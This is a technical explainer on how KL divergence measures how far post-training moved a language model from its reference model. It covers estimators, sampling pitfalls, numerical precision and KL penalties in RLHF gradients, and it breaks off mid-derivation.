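# KL divergence from the reference model as a measure of how much post-training changed a language model

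## What KL divergence between a tuned and a base model measures

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951. People who train language models use it to compare a model before and after a round of training. They give both versions the same text and calculate how much their probabilities for the next token differ.

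A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any preceding text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software produces a response by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents but little else. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes post-training, which follows, as a sequence of stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to people's choices between responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model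 with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

Lambert shows the effect with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush and went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and what kind of year 2009 was. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and then stopped.

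KL divergence measures how much post-training changed a language model by comparing the probabilities that a tuned model and a reference model assign to text. The tuned model is the model after the post-training under study. The reference model is the fixed model it is compared with, often the pretrained base but sometimes a later checkpoint. Other ways to assess the change include comparing the two models' weights or benchmark scores, or reading a few hundred responses.

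### From one token to a whole response

Take a single point in a text. Let *p*(*v*) be the tuned model's probability for token *v* and *q*(*v*) the reference model's. The per-token KL at that point is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v}p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The logarithm inside the sum is the log-ratio for a token, which is positive if training raised the token's probability and negative if training lowered it. The formula averages the log-ratios, weighted by the tuned model's probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

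Suppose only "yes" and "no" are possible, the base model gives each 0.5, and the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61, and their weighted average, the KL divergence, is 0.37 nats. A single log-ratio can be negative, but the KL divergence cannot, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If the tuned model regularly uses a token, the divergence grows without limit as the base model's probability for that token approaches zero.

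KL(tuned || base) is the average amount of evidence, in nats, that text from the tuned model provides for the tuned model over the base. For someone who knows both models' probabilities and starts at even odds, three nats of evidence would move the odds to about 20 to 1 in favor of the tuned model.

For whole responses the definition stays the same, except that the sum now runs over every possible response. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this set is infinite, so nobody should expect to compute the exact value for two neural models. Still, the sequence-level KL has a useful structure. Both models build a response *y* to a prompt *x* from left to right, so the probability of the response is a product of next-token probabilities, and the log-ratio of the response is a sum:

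$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Now average both sides over responses from *p*. At position *t*, hold the preceding text fixed and average over the next token alone. That inner average is exactly the per-token KL at that point. Averaging over the preceding texts as well gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

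The sequence-level KL is the expected sum of the per-token KLs along text sampled from the first distribution. The end-of-response marker counts as a token, so changes in response length also contribute.

The sequence-level KL(tuned || base) is an average over text sampled from the tuned model. Adding up the KL at every token of a human-written solution is a legitimate way to compare the two models, but it doesn't give their sequence-level KL, because the tuned model might rarely produce that solution.

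The chain rule also shows that very different changes can produce the same total. A tuned model that differs from its base by 0.02 nats at each of 1,000 tokens has a total of 20 nats, and so does one that differs by 20 nats in a one-token response. Moving a 50–50 choice to 60–40 gives a divergence of about 0.02 nats, whereas 20 nats at one token results if the tuned model always picks a token that the base would pick about once in 485 million draws. The average per token distinguishes these two cases, at 0.02 and 20 nats, but it can also hide a large change. If a 1,000-token response has all 20 nats at one position and none at the other 999, both its total and its average match the first case, so telling them apart requires the values at individual positions.

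### Four choices behind a reported number

A claim that a model "moved 10 nats" means little unless the reader knows the reference model, the direction of the KL divergence, the prompts, and whether the figure is a sum or an average.

The reference model varies and is often not a base model. According to Lambert, KL penalties in training most often use the instruction-tuned model as the reference, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) always uses what it calls the initial base model, but one of these models is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. KL divergence from that model therefore leaves out the changes made by Meta's post-training. For its story-continuation tasks, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used GPT-2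 after further training on a corpus of books, with a lowered sampling temperature, which concentrates probability on the likelier tokens.

The value of KL divergence depends on its direction. In the yes/no example, KL(tuned || base) was 0.37 nats, while KL(base || tuned) is 0.51. The difference can be much larger. If the base model answers half the time in English and half in French, and training reduces the probability of French to one in a million without changing anything within either language, KL(tuned || base) is about 0.69 nats and KL(base || tuned) about 6.2. If training instead raises French from one in a million to half of all answers, the two values swap. KL(tuned || base) is therefore sensitive to the tuned model doing things the base model hardly ever did and fairly insensitive to it dropping things the base model did, while the reverse is true of KL(base || tuned).

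Most work on reinforcement learning reports KL(tuned || reference), which both Shah and colleagues and Lambert call the "reverse" KL. One exception is a study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, summarised by Lambert, which relates forgetting to KL(base || tuned). Writing out the order is safer than using "forward" or "reverse", because those terms depend on which distribution an author regards as the target.

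The KL value also depends on the prompts. Each prompt has its own sequence-level KL, and papers usually report an average over a set of prompts, such as school mathematics problems or excerpts from novels. An average over mathematics prompts doesn't directly show how training changed the model's answers to medical questions. Sampling settings matter too, because changing the temperature changes the distributions being compared.

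In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues steered training towards a KL divergence of 6 nats for one writing style and 10 nats for another. These are totals over 24-token continuations, so the averages are 0.25 and about 0.42 nats per token. At 0.25 nats per token, a 1,000-token chain of reasoning would total 250 nats. Comparing a 10-nat figure from 2019 with one from a recent reasoning model is therefore of little use without checking the length of the text each covers.

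### Why it is not a distance

Practitioners often say "KL distance", which Lambert accepts as a colloquialism while noting that KL divergence lacks the formal properties of a distance. It is asymmetric, and it does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which matters in practice for models trained in several stages.

In the yes/no example, the base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, an SFT stage raises it to 0.7, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.9. Measured as KL(later || earlier), the divergence is 0.08 nats for the first step and 0.12 for the second. The KL from the final model to the base is 0.37 nats, which is more than the sum of the two steps, 0.20. This couldn't happen if KL were a true distance. So a developer who reports a small divergence at every stage, each measured from the previous checkpoint, hasn't shown that the final model is close to the pretrained one, and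 can't add the figures to get an upper bound on the divergence between them.

Some studies avoid these troubles by using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. It compares each distribution with the midpoint of the two, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, used Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare base and tuned models at each position in the tuned model's responses. It is symmetric, so there is no direction to choose. It never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate an average. It also stays finite if one model gives a token zero probability. This mattered because the team worked mostly with truncated distributions, which keep only the most likely tokens up to a certain total probability. A token can be kept in one model's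 distribution and dropped from the other's, and KL may then be undefined.

JS divergence is useful for finding where two models disagree, but its ceiling makes it a poor measure of how extreme the disagreement is. Suppose the tuned model always picks a token to which the base model gave a probability of one in a thousand. The JS divergence is about 0.689 nats. If that probability falls to one in a billion, JS rises only to 0.693, while KL(tuned || base) rises from 6.9 to 20.7. Per-token JS values also don't generally add up to the sequence-level JS divergence, because the sequence-level value has the same ceiling of about 0.69 and a sum over many positions can exceed it.

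### The KL-penalised objective

KL became a standard quantity in language-model work largely because developers put it into the training objective. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, π the model in training and π_ref the reference. For a given prompt, training aims to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

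The coefficient β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference.

Without the KL penalty, the policy that maximizes expected reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or spreads it over several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would be a problem even with a flawless reward, because nobody wants a model that can produce only one text, however good the text is.

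With the penalty the optimum is quite different, and it takes a few lines to find. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *Z*(*x*) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Take logarithms, solve for the reward, and substitute it into the objective. The result is

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

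The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only at π = π*, so π* is the optimum. It is the reference distribution with each response's probability scaled by exp(reward/β).

Suppose the reference model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With β = 1, the optimal model solves it 23% of the time, at a KL of 0.07 nats. With β = 0.1, it solves the problem more than 99.9% of the time, at a KL of 2.3 nats. In both cases, the correct responses keep the same probabilities relative to one another, and any response with zero probability under the reference still has zero probability. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

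Real training only approximates this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from their reference model and reweighting them by the formula. After two million training samples, their trained models were still well below the best reward possible at the same KL, but longer training closed most of the gap.

The penalty predates chat models. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues reward while being penalized for departing from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to small recurrent networks that generated melodies and descriptions of molecules, with a frozen copy of the pretrained network as the prior. They worried that hand-written rewards, such as rules of music theory, are incomplete, and that plain reinforcement learning would overwrite what the network had learned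 from data.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2, using rewards learned from human comparisons. They used the KL penalty to preserve variety and to keep the model in the range of text where the reward model is still valid. The penalty was also part of the task itself in the style tasks, where labellers judged only style and the KL term had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Runs with the same penalty coefficient β sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so for some experiments the team adjusted β during training to hold the KL near a target.

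KL divergence can be measured whether or not training penalised it. The Qwen Pilot Team measured divergence in a model trained with DAPO, an RLVR method with no KL term. The presence or absence of a penalty doesn't by itself show how far a model moved.

### What "change" can mean

KL divergence measures how much the tuned model's output probabilities differ from the base model's. People who quote it often want to know how the model's behaviour changed or whether it gained a new ability, but neither can be inferred directly from KL divergence.

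A model's behaviour also depends on how software turns its probabilities into text. Suppose the software always picks the most likely token, and there are only two candidates. If training raises the leading token's probability from 0.6 to 0.95, KL(tuned || base) is 0.33 nats, but the output stays the same. If training lowers it from 0.52 to 0.48, the KL is only 0.003 nats, but the output switches to the other token. With random sampling, the relation between KL and behaviour is smoother, but it still matters which tokens' probabilities changed. A divergence of twenty nats could come from changes to greetings and headings, or from changes to whether the model complies with a dangerous request.

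The claim that post-training added a new ability is even stronger, because it concerns what the reference model could have done with a fair number of attempts or a better prompt, not only what it usually does. In Lambert's example, both models gave the right president's name, so post-training didn't teach that fact.

The summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues are harder to interpret. On 30 news articles, they judged 6 of the untuned model's summaries accurate, against 29 from the model after reinforcement learning. The tuned model copied whole sentences from the articles 98% of the time, and the untuned model already copied occasionally. One explanation the team offers is that training reinforced the copying because copied sentences tend to be true. If so, training changed the model's behaviour a lot but added little or no new ability. Checking this would require testing the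 untuned model, for instance by drawing many summaries of each article and counting how often an accurate one appears.

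## Estimating the divergence from samples

A researcher can compute the per-token KL at one position exactly by running both models on the same text and summing the terms over the vocabulary. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, put modern vocabularies at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, and a computer can easily sum that many terms.

The same sum over whole responses has too many terms to compute. With 130,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 17 billion possible responses of two tokens and about 10¹⁰² of twenty. Amini and colleagues mention that the sum can be computed for some very simple models, such as deterministic finite-state automata.

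Researchers therefore estimate the divergence from samples. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives the usual procedure in a few lines of code. The tuned model generates a response, and both models are run over it to get the log-probability each assigns to its tokens. These are summed for each model, and subtracting the base model's total from the tuned model's gives the log-ratio of that response. The average log-ratio over a few hundred responses estimates the sequence-level KL(tuned || base).

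### k1, k2 and k3

The log-ratio of a single sample can be a long way from the average. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post about a shortcut he had used in his own code, compared three formulas that use nothing but the two models' probabilities for the sampled token. Let *r* be the base model's probability for that token divided by the tuned model's. Then

$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\log r$$

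k1 is the log-ratio itself, so its mean is correct by definition. When the models are close, though, its positive and negative values almost cancel, and the average is far smaller than a typical sample.

k3 reduces this noise by adding a second quantity to k1 that averages zero and tends to move the opposite way, which statisticians call a control variate. The quantity is *r* − 1. Over tokens drawn from the tuned model *p*, with *q* as the base model, the average of *r* is

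$$\sum_v p(v)\,\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}=\sum_v q(v)=1$$

So k1 + λ(*r* − 1) has the correct mean for any fixed λ. When a token has a high *r*, k1 is low and the added term is high, so the two partly offset each other. The λ that minimises the variance depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate, so Schulman set it to 1. With λ = 1, k3 is also never negative, because log *r* never exceeds *r* − 1. However, k3 has the correct mean only if the tuned model gives some probability to every token that the base model can produce. Otherwise *r* averages less than 1, and k3 is too low on average.

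k2 is never negative either, but its mean is generally wrong. Write *x* for the log-ratio, so that *r* = e⁻ˣ. Then

$$k_3=e^{-x}-1+x=\frac{x^2}{2}-\frac{x^3}{6}+\cdots$$

The first term in the Taylor expansion of k3 in the log-ratio is k2, so the two are almost equal when log-ratios are small. k3 is unbiased, and the gap between it and k2 widens as the models move apart.

All three formulas can also estimate KL(base || tuned) if a researcher samples from the base model and swaps the two models' roles. Schulman gives a formula, *r* log *r* − (*r* − 1), that avoids the new samples because its average over the tuned model's text is KL(base || tuned).

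### How the gap between the models affects k3

The yes/no example from earlier illustrates these properties. The base model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each. Training moves these to 0.9 and 0.1 in one case, and only to 0.55 and 0.45 in the other.

| Quantity, in nats | Tuned (0.9, 0.1) | Tuned (0.55, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| True KL, and the mean of k1 and of k3 | 0.368 | 0.0050 |
| Mean of k2 | 0.285 | 0.0050 |
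| Standard deviation of k1 | 0.659 | 0.0998 |
| Standard deviation of k3 | 0.674 | 0.0007 |

When the tuned model gives "yes" probability 0.9 and "no" probability 0.1, k1 is 0.588 for "yes" and −1.609 for "no", and k3 is 0.143 for "yes" and 2.391 for "no". Weighting by the tuned model's probabilities gives k1 and k3 the same average, 0.368. k2 averages 0.285, which is 23% too low. k3 has no advantage over k1 here, since its variance is slightly higher (0.455 versus 0.434).

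When the tuned model's probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, k1's standard deviation is about 20 times the KL it estimates. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the KL takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and about two with k3. In the 0.9 case, the same precision takes about 320 samples with k1 and 340 with k3.

The reason is Schulman's choice of λ = 1. This is nearly optimal for the close pair of models, where the best λ is 0.99. For the distant pair the best λ is 0.49, so a λ of 1 overcorrects and replaces the original noise with slightly more noise of the opposite sign. In general, k3 has a lower variance than k1 only if the best λ is above one half.

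Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2, but he tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with the same spread and different means. At a KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. At a KL of 0.5, it was 2 times for k1 and 1.7 times for k3. k3 therefore still had the lower standard deviation at a KL above 0.368, theKL at which it falls behind k1 in the yes/no example. k3 does badly when the tuned model rarely picks a token that the base model makes likely. It is about 992 for a token that training made a thousand times less likely, but only 5.9 for one that training made a thousand times more likely. k2's bias also depends on the distributions. k2 overestimated the KL by 25% in Schulman's second test, but it underestimates the KL in the yes/no example.

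Response length matters even more. k3 can use the ratio for a whole response, or use the ratio for each token and add up the results. Both versions have the correct mean, but their variances can differ greatly because the whole-response ratio is the product of all the token ratios. Suppose a response consists of 1,000 independent choices, each 55–45 under the tuned model and 50–50 under the base. The true KL is 5.0 nats. The standard deviation for one response is 3.2 nats with k1, about 150 with k3 on the whole response, and 0.02 with k3 token by token. Shah and colleagues describe the token-by-token sum as common practice. They also show that an estimator with the correct mean can still give training a biased gradient.

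### Replacing the sampled token with an average

k1, k2 and k3 all discard most of what the models computed. At every position both models produced a full set of next-token probabilities, and the formulas use only the pair for the token that was drawn. Amini and colleagues use all of them. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample a response from the tuned model.
2. At each position, keep the preceding text fixed and compute the exact per-token KL over the vocabulary.
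3. Add these values over the response, including the end-of-response marker.
4. Repeat for more responses and average the totals.

The chain rule guarantees the correct mean, because step 2 replaces each sampled log-ratio with its average over possible next tokens. Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellization. It removes the noise from sampling the token at each position, but not the noise from sampling the preceding text. The one-token yes/no example has no preceding text, so every sample gives exactly 0.368. The estimate also can't be negative, because each term is an exact KL divergence.

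Amini and colleagues argue that computing the exact KL at each position adds almost no overhead, since a model has to compute the full set of probabilities anyway to sample. That is true of running time, but memory is a bigger problem. Zhang and Ba point out that a training system has to store a vocabulary-sized list for both models at every position. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens and four bytes per number, the lists for a 1,000-token response take up about half a gigabyte per model. Someone who only wants to measure the divergence can compute the KL one position at a time and discard the lists.

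Amini and colleagues tested the method with a reference model made by training GPT-2 on IMDB film reviews. They tuned this model to write positive reviews, using direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. They then sampled 4,000 continuations from the tuned model for each of 512 review openings, which were two to eight tokens long. The sequence-level KL averaged 6.76 nats. With one continuation per opening, the standard deviation was 0.16 for k1 and 0.11 for the Rao-Blackwellized estimate. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate therefore has about half the variance, and k1 would need about twice as many samples to match it.

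k3, which they applied to whole continuations, did badly. It averaged 6.28 instead of 6.76, with a standard deviation of 2.54. Fitting λ from 1,000 samples removed the damage but gained nothing over k1. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability. Missing samples could also explain it. k3 minus k1 is *r* − 1, so a shortfall of 0.48 means that *r* averaged about 0.52 in the samples when it should average one. That would happen if the tuned model almost never wrote the negative reviews that make up much of the reference model's output. The result is a good reason not to use k3 on whole responses, but it doesn't show how token-by-token k3 would have done.

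Amini and colleagues also claim to prove that their estimator never has a higher variance than k1. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original paper, shows that this is false in general and gives a counterexample. For a simple case, suppose the tuned model outputs "yes" with probability 0.9 and stops, or outputs "no" with probability 0.1 and then always adds a particular second word. The base model gives "yes" and "no" probability 0.5 each, and adds that word after "no" with probability 1/9. Both possible responses are then exactly 1.8 times as likely under the tuned model, so k1 always gives the correct answer, 0.588 nats. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate has the same mean, but it is 0.368 after "yes" and 2.565 after "no", a standard deviation of 0.66. It varies because it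 averages the log-ratio at each position separately, so the low log-ratio for "no" no longer offsets the high one for the next word, as it does in k1.

Such cases seem to be uncommon. Re and colleagues found a lower variance in every configuration they tested. When they repeated the film-review experiment with single samples, the standard deviation was 3.32 for k1 and 2.05 for the Rao-Blackwellized estimate, a 62% cut in variance. These figures are probably larger than the original ones because they describe one opening, not an average over 512. As a safeguard, they also propose blending the two estimates with a fitted weight. With the ideal weight, the blend can't have a higher variance than k1. In the repeated experiment, the blend lowered the standard deviation further, to 1.90.

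### Text from the wrong model

Every estimate of KL(tuned || base) so far has assumed that the tuned model generated the text, and lowering the variance does not help if the samples come from a different distribution. PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* is a library function that computes k3 token by token. According to its documentation, the average over tokens that the tuned model did not generate is still a non-negative divergence, but it does not estimate KL in either direction.

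The error can be large. In the 0.9 and 0.1 example, with text sampled from the base model instead, k3 averages 1.27 nats, while KL(tuned || base) is 0.368 and KL(base || tuned) is 0.511. k1 averages −0.511, which is KL(base || tuned) with the sign reversed. On human-written text, neither k1 nor k3 estimates a KL divergence between the two models.

This is common in reinforcement learning, because training systems often generate text in large batches with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The standard correction weights each sample by the tuned model's probability for the text divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. Amini and colleagues weight the whole response. Zhang and Ba weight each token separately, which corrects the choice of the next token but still averages the per-token KL over contexts written by the older model. Weighting the whole response corrects the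 contexts too, but Shah and colleagues warn that these weights vary enormously for long responses. In the example of 1,000 choices at 55–45, by the usual rule for effective sample size, about 21,000 responses from the base model would be needed to match one from the tuned model. For a one-off measurement, generating new text from the tuned model is much easier.

### Top-k and top-p truncation

Truncated sampling creates the same mismatch and is easy to overlook. Top-k sampling allows only the *k* most likely tokens, and top-p sampling allows only the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches *p*. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities. If the tuned model gives "yes" 0.9 and top-p is set to 0.9, the output is always "yes". If the researcher scores this text with the tuned model's untruncated probabilities, k1 is always 0.588 and k3 is always 0.143. The KL of the untruncated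 model is 0.368, and that of the truncated model, which wrote the text, is 0.693. More samples won't bring either estimate closer to either value. The average of *r* gives a simple warning, since it should be about one and here *r* is always 0.556.

Truncation itself changes the model. The KL from a truncated distribution to the full one is minus the logarithm of the probability kept, so top-p at 0.95 can add as much as 0.051 nats per token, or 51 nats over 1,000 tokens, without any training. Truncating the reference model is worse, because KL(tuned || reference) becomes infinite if the tuned model can produce any token that the reference has dropped. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-$k$ Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) contains the same result for attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. The KL from the full distribution to the truncated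 one is infinite, while the reverse is finite.

Researchers also truncate the calculation, even when they sample from the full distribution, because storing a few dozen probabilities per position takes far less memory than storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Two common ways of truncating give different answers. One adds up the ordinary KL terms for the tokens kept. The other rescales both models' probabilities over those tokens and then computes the KL. In the 0.9 and 0.1 example, where the true value is 0.368 nats, keeping only the top token gives 0.529 nats with the first method and zero with the second.

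*k* = 1 is an extreme case, and a larger *k* normally brings both figures much closer to the true value. But rescaling still measures whether the models agree on the relative probabilities of the leading tokens, which is different from the full KL. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) makes this point about training small probes to reproduce a model's predictions from its internal states. On GPT-2 Small, rescaling over the top 256 tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 GB. After this training, the full KL at the final layer was 0.054, compared with 0.043 after training on the full KL.

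Zhang and Ba found a way to save memory without introducing bias. They compute the terms for the top *k* tokens exactly, sample one token from the rest of the vocabulary, and multiply its log-ratio by the total probability of all tokens outside the top *k*. The sum has the correct mean for any *k*. Leaving out the sampled token is tolerable when *k* is large, since little probability remains, but sampling more text does not reduce the resulting bias.

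### Averaging over length

Many papers divide KL by the number of tokens, which can be done in two ways. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a total of 5 nats, and another has 990 tokens and a total of 9.9 nats. Dividing each total by its own length and then averaging gives 0.255 nats per token. Dividing the combined total by the combined number of tokens gives 0.0149, which is 17 times smaller. Only this pooled figure, multiplied by the mean length of 500 tokens, gives the sequence-level estimate of 7.45 nats per response. The first method gives each token in a short response far more weight than each token in a long one.

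Unbiased estimators have the same mean for a response's total divergence, but dividing each response's estimate by its length gives them different means. This happens because the length depends on which tokens the model drew. In a simple example, "yes" ends the response after one token, while "no" leads to nine more tokens to which both models assign the same probabilities. If the tuned model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the reference model gives each 0.5, the total averages 0.368 under every unbiased method. After division by length, k1 averages 0.513, k3 averages 0.153 and the Rao-Blackwellized estimate averages 0.335. More data doesn't shrink these gaps. It is safer to sum the estimates over all responses, then divide by the total number of tokens.

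A limit on response length also restricts the measurement to the text before the limit. Because per-token KL is never negative, the divergence over complete responses is at least as large as the divergence up to the limit. Shah and colleagues, for example, stopped responses at 1,024 tokens in their main experiments.

### Too few samples

If Re and colleagues' standard deviation of 3.32 nats for k1 is typical of one prompt, an estimate from twenty responses has a standard error of 0.74 nats, about 11% of the divergence in the film-review experiment. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate reduces the standard error to 0.46 nats. With either estimator, two checkpoints whose divergences differ by half a nat would be hard to tell apart.

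That error covers only the variation between responses to the same prompt. The divergence also varies between prompts, so even 10,000 responses to one prompt give a precise estimate only for that prompt. For an average over a set of prompts, one response to each of 1,000 prompts is usually better than 100 responses to each of ten, and the standard error should be calculated from the spread of the estimates across prompts.

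A standard error calculated from the samples can also be too small, because it can't reflect behaviour so rare that it appears in none of them. This especially affects k3, because tokens that the tuned model almost never picks can contribute much of its mean. If the samples contain none of those tokens, both the estimate and its standard error will be too low.

### Rounding when the models are nearly equal

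The last source of error is the computer's arithmetic. Amos (2026), in *On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions*, traces it to two kinds of subtraction. The first is between the two models' log-probabilities, which software usually rounds before subtracting. If the models are close enough, both numbers round to the same value and the log-ratio comes out as zero. In one of his examples, this happens in FP32, the standard 32-bit number format, when the true log-ratio is 10⁻⁸.

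BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps only two or three significant digits, so the problem starts much earlier. For example, BF16 rounds log-probabilities of −2.300 and −2.303 to the same number.

The second kind of subtraction can make the KL inaccurate even if the log-ratios are accurate. When the models are close, the exact sum over the vocabulary contains positive and negative terms much larger than their total, so small errors in them can exceed the total. k3 has a similar problem because its *r* − 1 and −log *r* terms nearly cancel, leaving about half the squared log-ratio. At a log-ratio of 10⁻⁸, a direct FP32 implementation returns exactly zero.

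To fix the log-ratio, Amos subtracts the models' raw scores before converting them to probabilities. For k3, he computes the small remainder directly from its series, *x*²/2 − *x*³/6 and so on. He also rewrites the exact KL as a sum of such remainders, which can't cancel because none of them is negative. The rewritten formulas are only for models that are nearly equal, and the one for the exact KL can overflow when the models are far apart.

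His examples isolate the arithmetic and don't measure its effect on a real training run. For a model that has moved several nats from its base, FP32 rounding is negligible. It becomes a concern in the first steps of training, when the tuned model is still almost identical to its reference, or when comparing two adjacent checkpoints. In those settings, a reported KL of exactly zero may only mean that the log-ratios were too small for the number format.

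### What a report should state

A usable report of KL names both checkpoints and gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the measurement. Here is an invented example, with the checkpoint names omitted: "KL(tuned || base) was 6.8 nats per response, with a standard error of 0.2 across prompts. We sampled one response to each of 500 held-out mathematics problems from the tuned model, at temperature 1, without top-k or top-p truncation and with a limit of 1,024 tokens. We computed the per-token KL over the full vocabulary in FP32 and summed it over each response."

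A report of KL divergence needs to state the direction, the reference model, the prompts and the model that generated the text. If that model was an older checkpoint, the report also needs to state how the researchers weighted the samples. Readers need the sampling settings to check whether the scored probabilities match the distribution the researchers sampled from, and the length limit to know how much of each response the figure covers. If the figure is per token, they also need the averaging method and the mean response length to convert it into a total.

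The choice of estimator matters less than these, provided the estimator has the correct mean and the report includes a standard error. For k3, the report should also state whether the ratios are for single tokens or whole responses. If the calculation kept only the top *k* tokens, the report should give *k* and explain how the remaining probability was handled.

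## How the estimator changes a KL penalty in training

An estimator of KL can have the correct mean and still make a bad penalty, because its gradient can be wrong. Training updates the model's parameters using the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the penalty changes with each parameter. In some common set-ups, the gradient is zero or points the wrong way.

### The term that automatic differentiation leaves out

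KL(tuned || reference) is an average over text from the tuned model. Changing the parameters therefore changes both the log-ratio of any given response and how often the model writes that response. For an estimator *k* and a tuned model π with parameters θ, the full gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta k(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[k(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big]$$

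Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients, treats the sampled text as fixed data. If a developer adds *k* to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, the software therefore computes only the first term of the gradient. A developer can instead treat *k* as a plain number and subtract β*k* from the reward. Reinforcement learning multiplies each response's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, so this gives only the second term. Shah and colleagues point out that using the estimator in both the loss and the reward gives the full gradient, provided the current model wrote the text.

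In the yes/no example, the base model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the tuned model gives "yes" 0.9, and the only parameter is the tuned model's log-odds of "yes". The correct gradient of the KL is 0.198, which is positive, so minimising the KL lowers the log-odds and moves the tuned model back towards 50–50.

| Estimator | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward | Gradient in both |
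|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.198 | −0.101 | 0.097 |
| k3 | 0.400 | −0.202 | 0.198 |

k1 in the loss has no effect on average, whatever the value of β. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so the gradient of k1 is just the gradient of log π, which always averages zero because probabilities sum to one. All it adds to training is noise.

k3 in the loss gives 0.400, which is exactly the gradient of KL(base || tuned). Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace this to the *r* − 1 that Schulman added to k1 to reduce noise. The multiplier λ on that term doesn't affect the mean of the estimate, but the strength of the penalty is proportional to λ, so the whole regularising effect comes from that term.

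k3 in the reward is worse, because here it pushes the tuned model further from the base. The tuned model says "no" too rarely, and k3 is much larger for "no" than for "yes". Subtracting k3 from the reward therefore punishes "no" more and makes it rarer still. For a single choice like this one, the result is always the gradient of KL(tuned || base) minus that of KL(base || tuned). The two nearly cancel when the models are close, so k3 in the reward then has almost no effect.

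k2 gives the correct gradient in the loss, even though its own mean is wrong.

### Penalising a token for what follows it

A response has many tokens, and an early one affects the text that later ones follow. Writing ℓ for the log-ratio of a single token, the gradient of the sequence-level KL is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\ell_s\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

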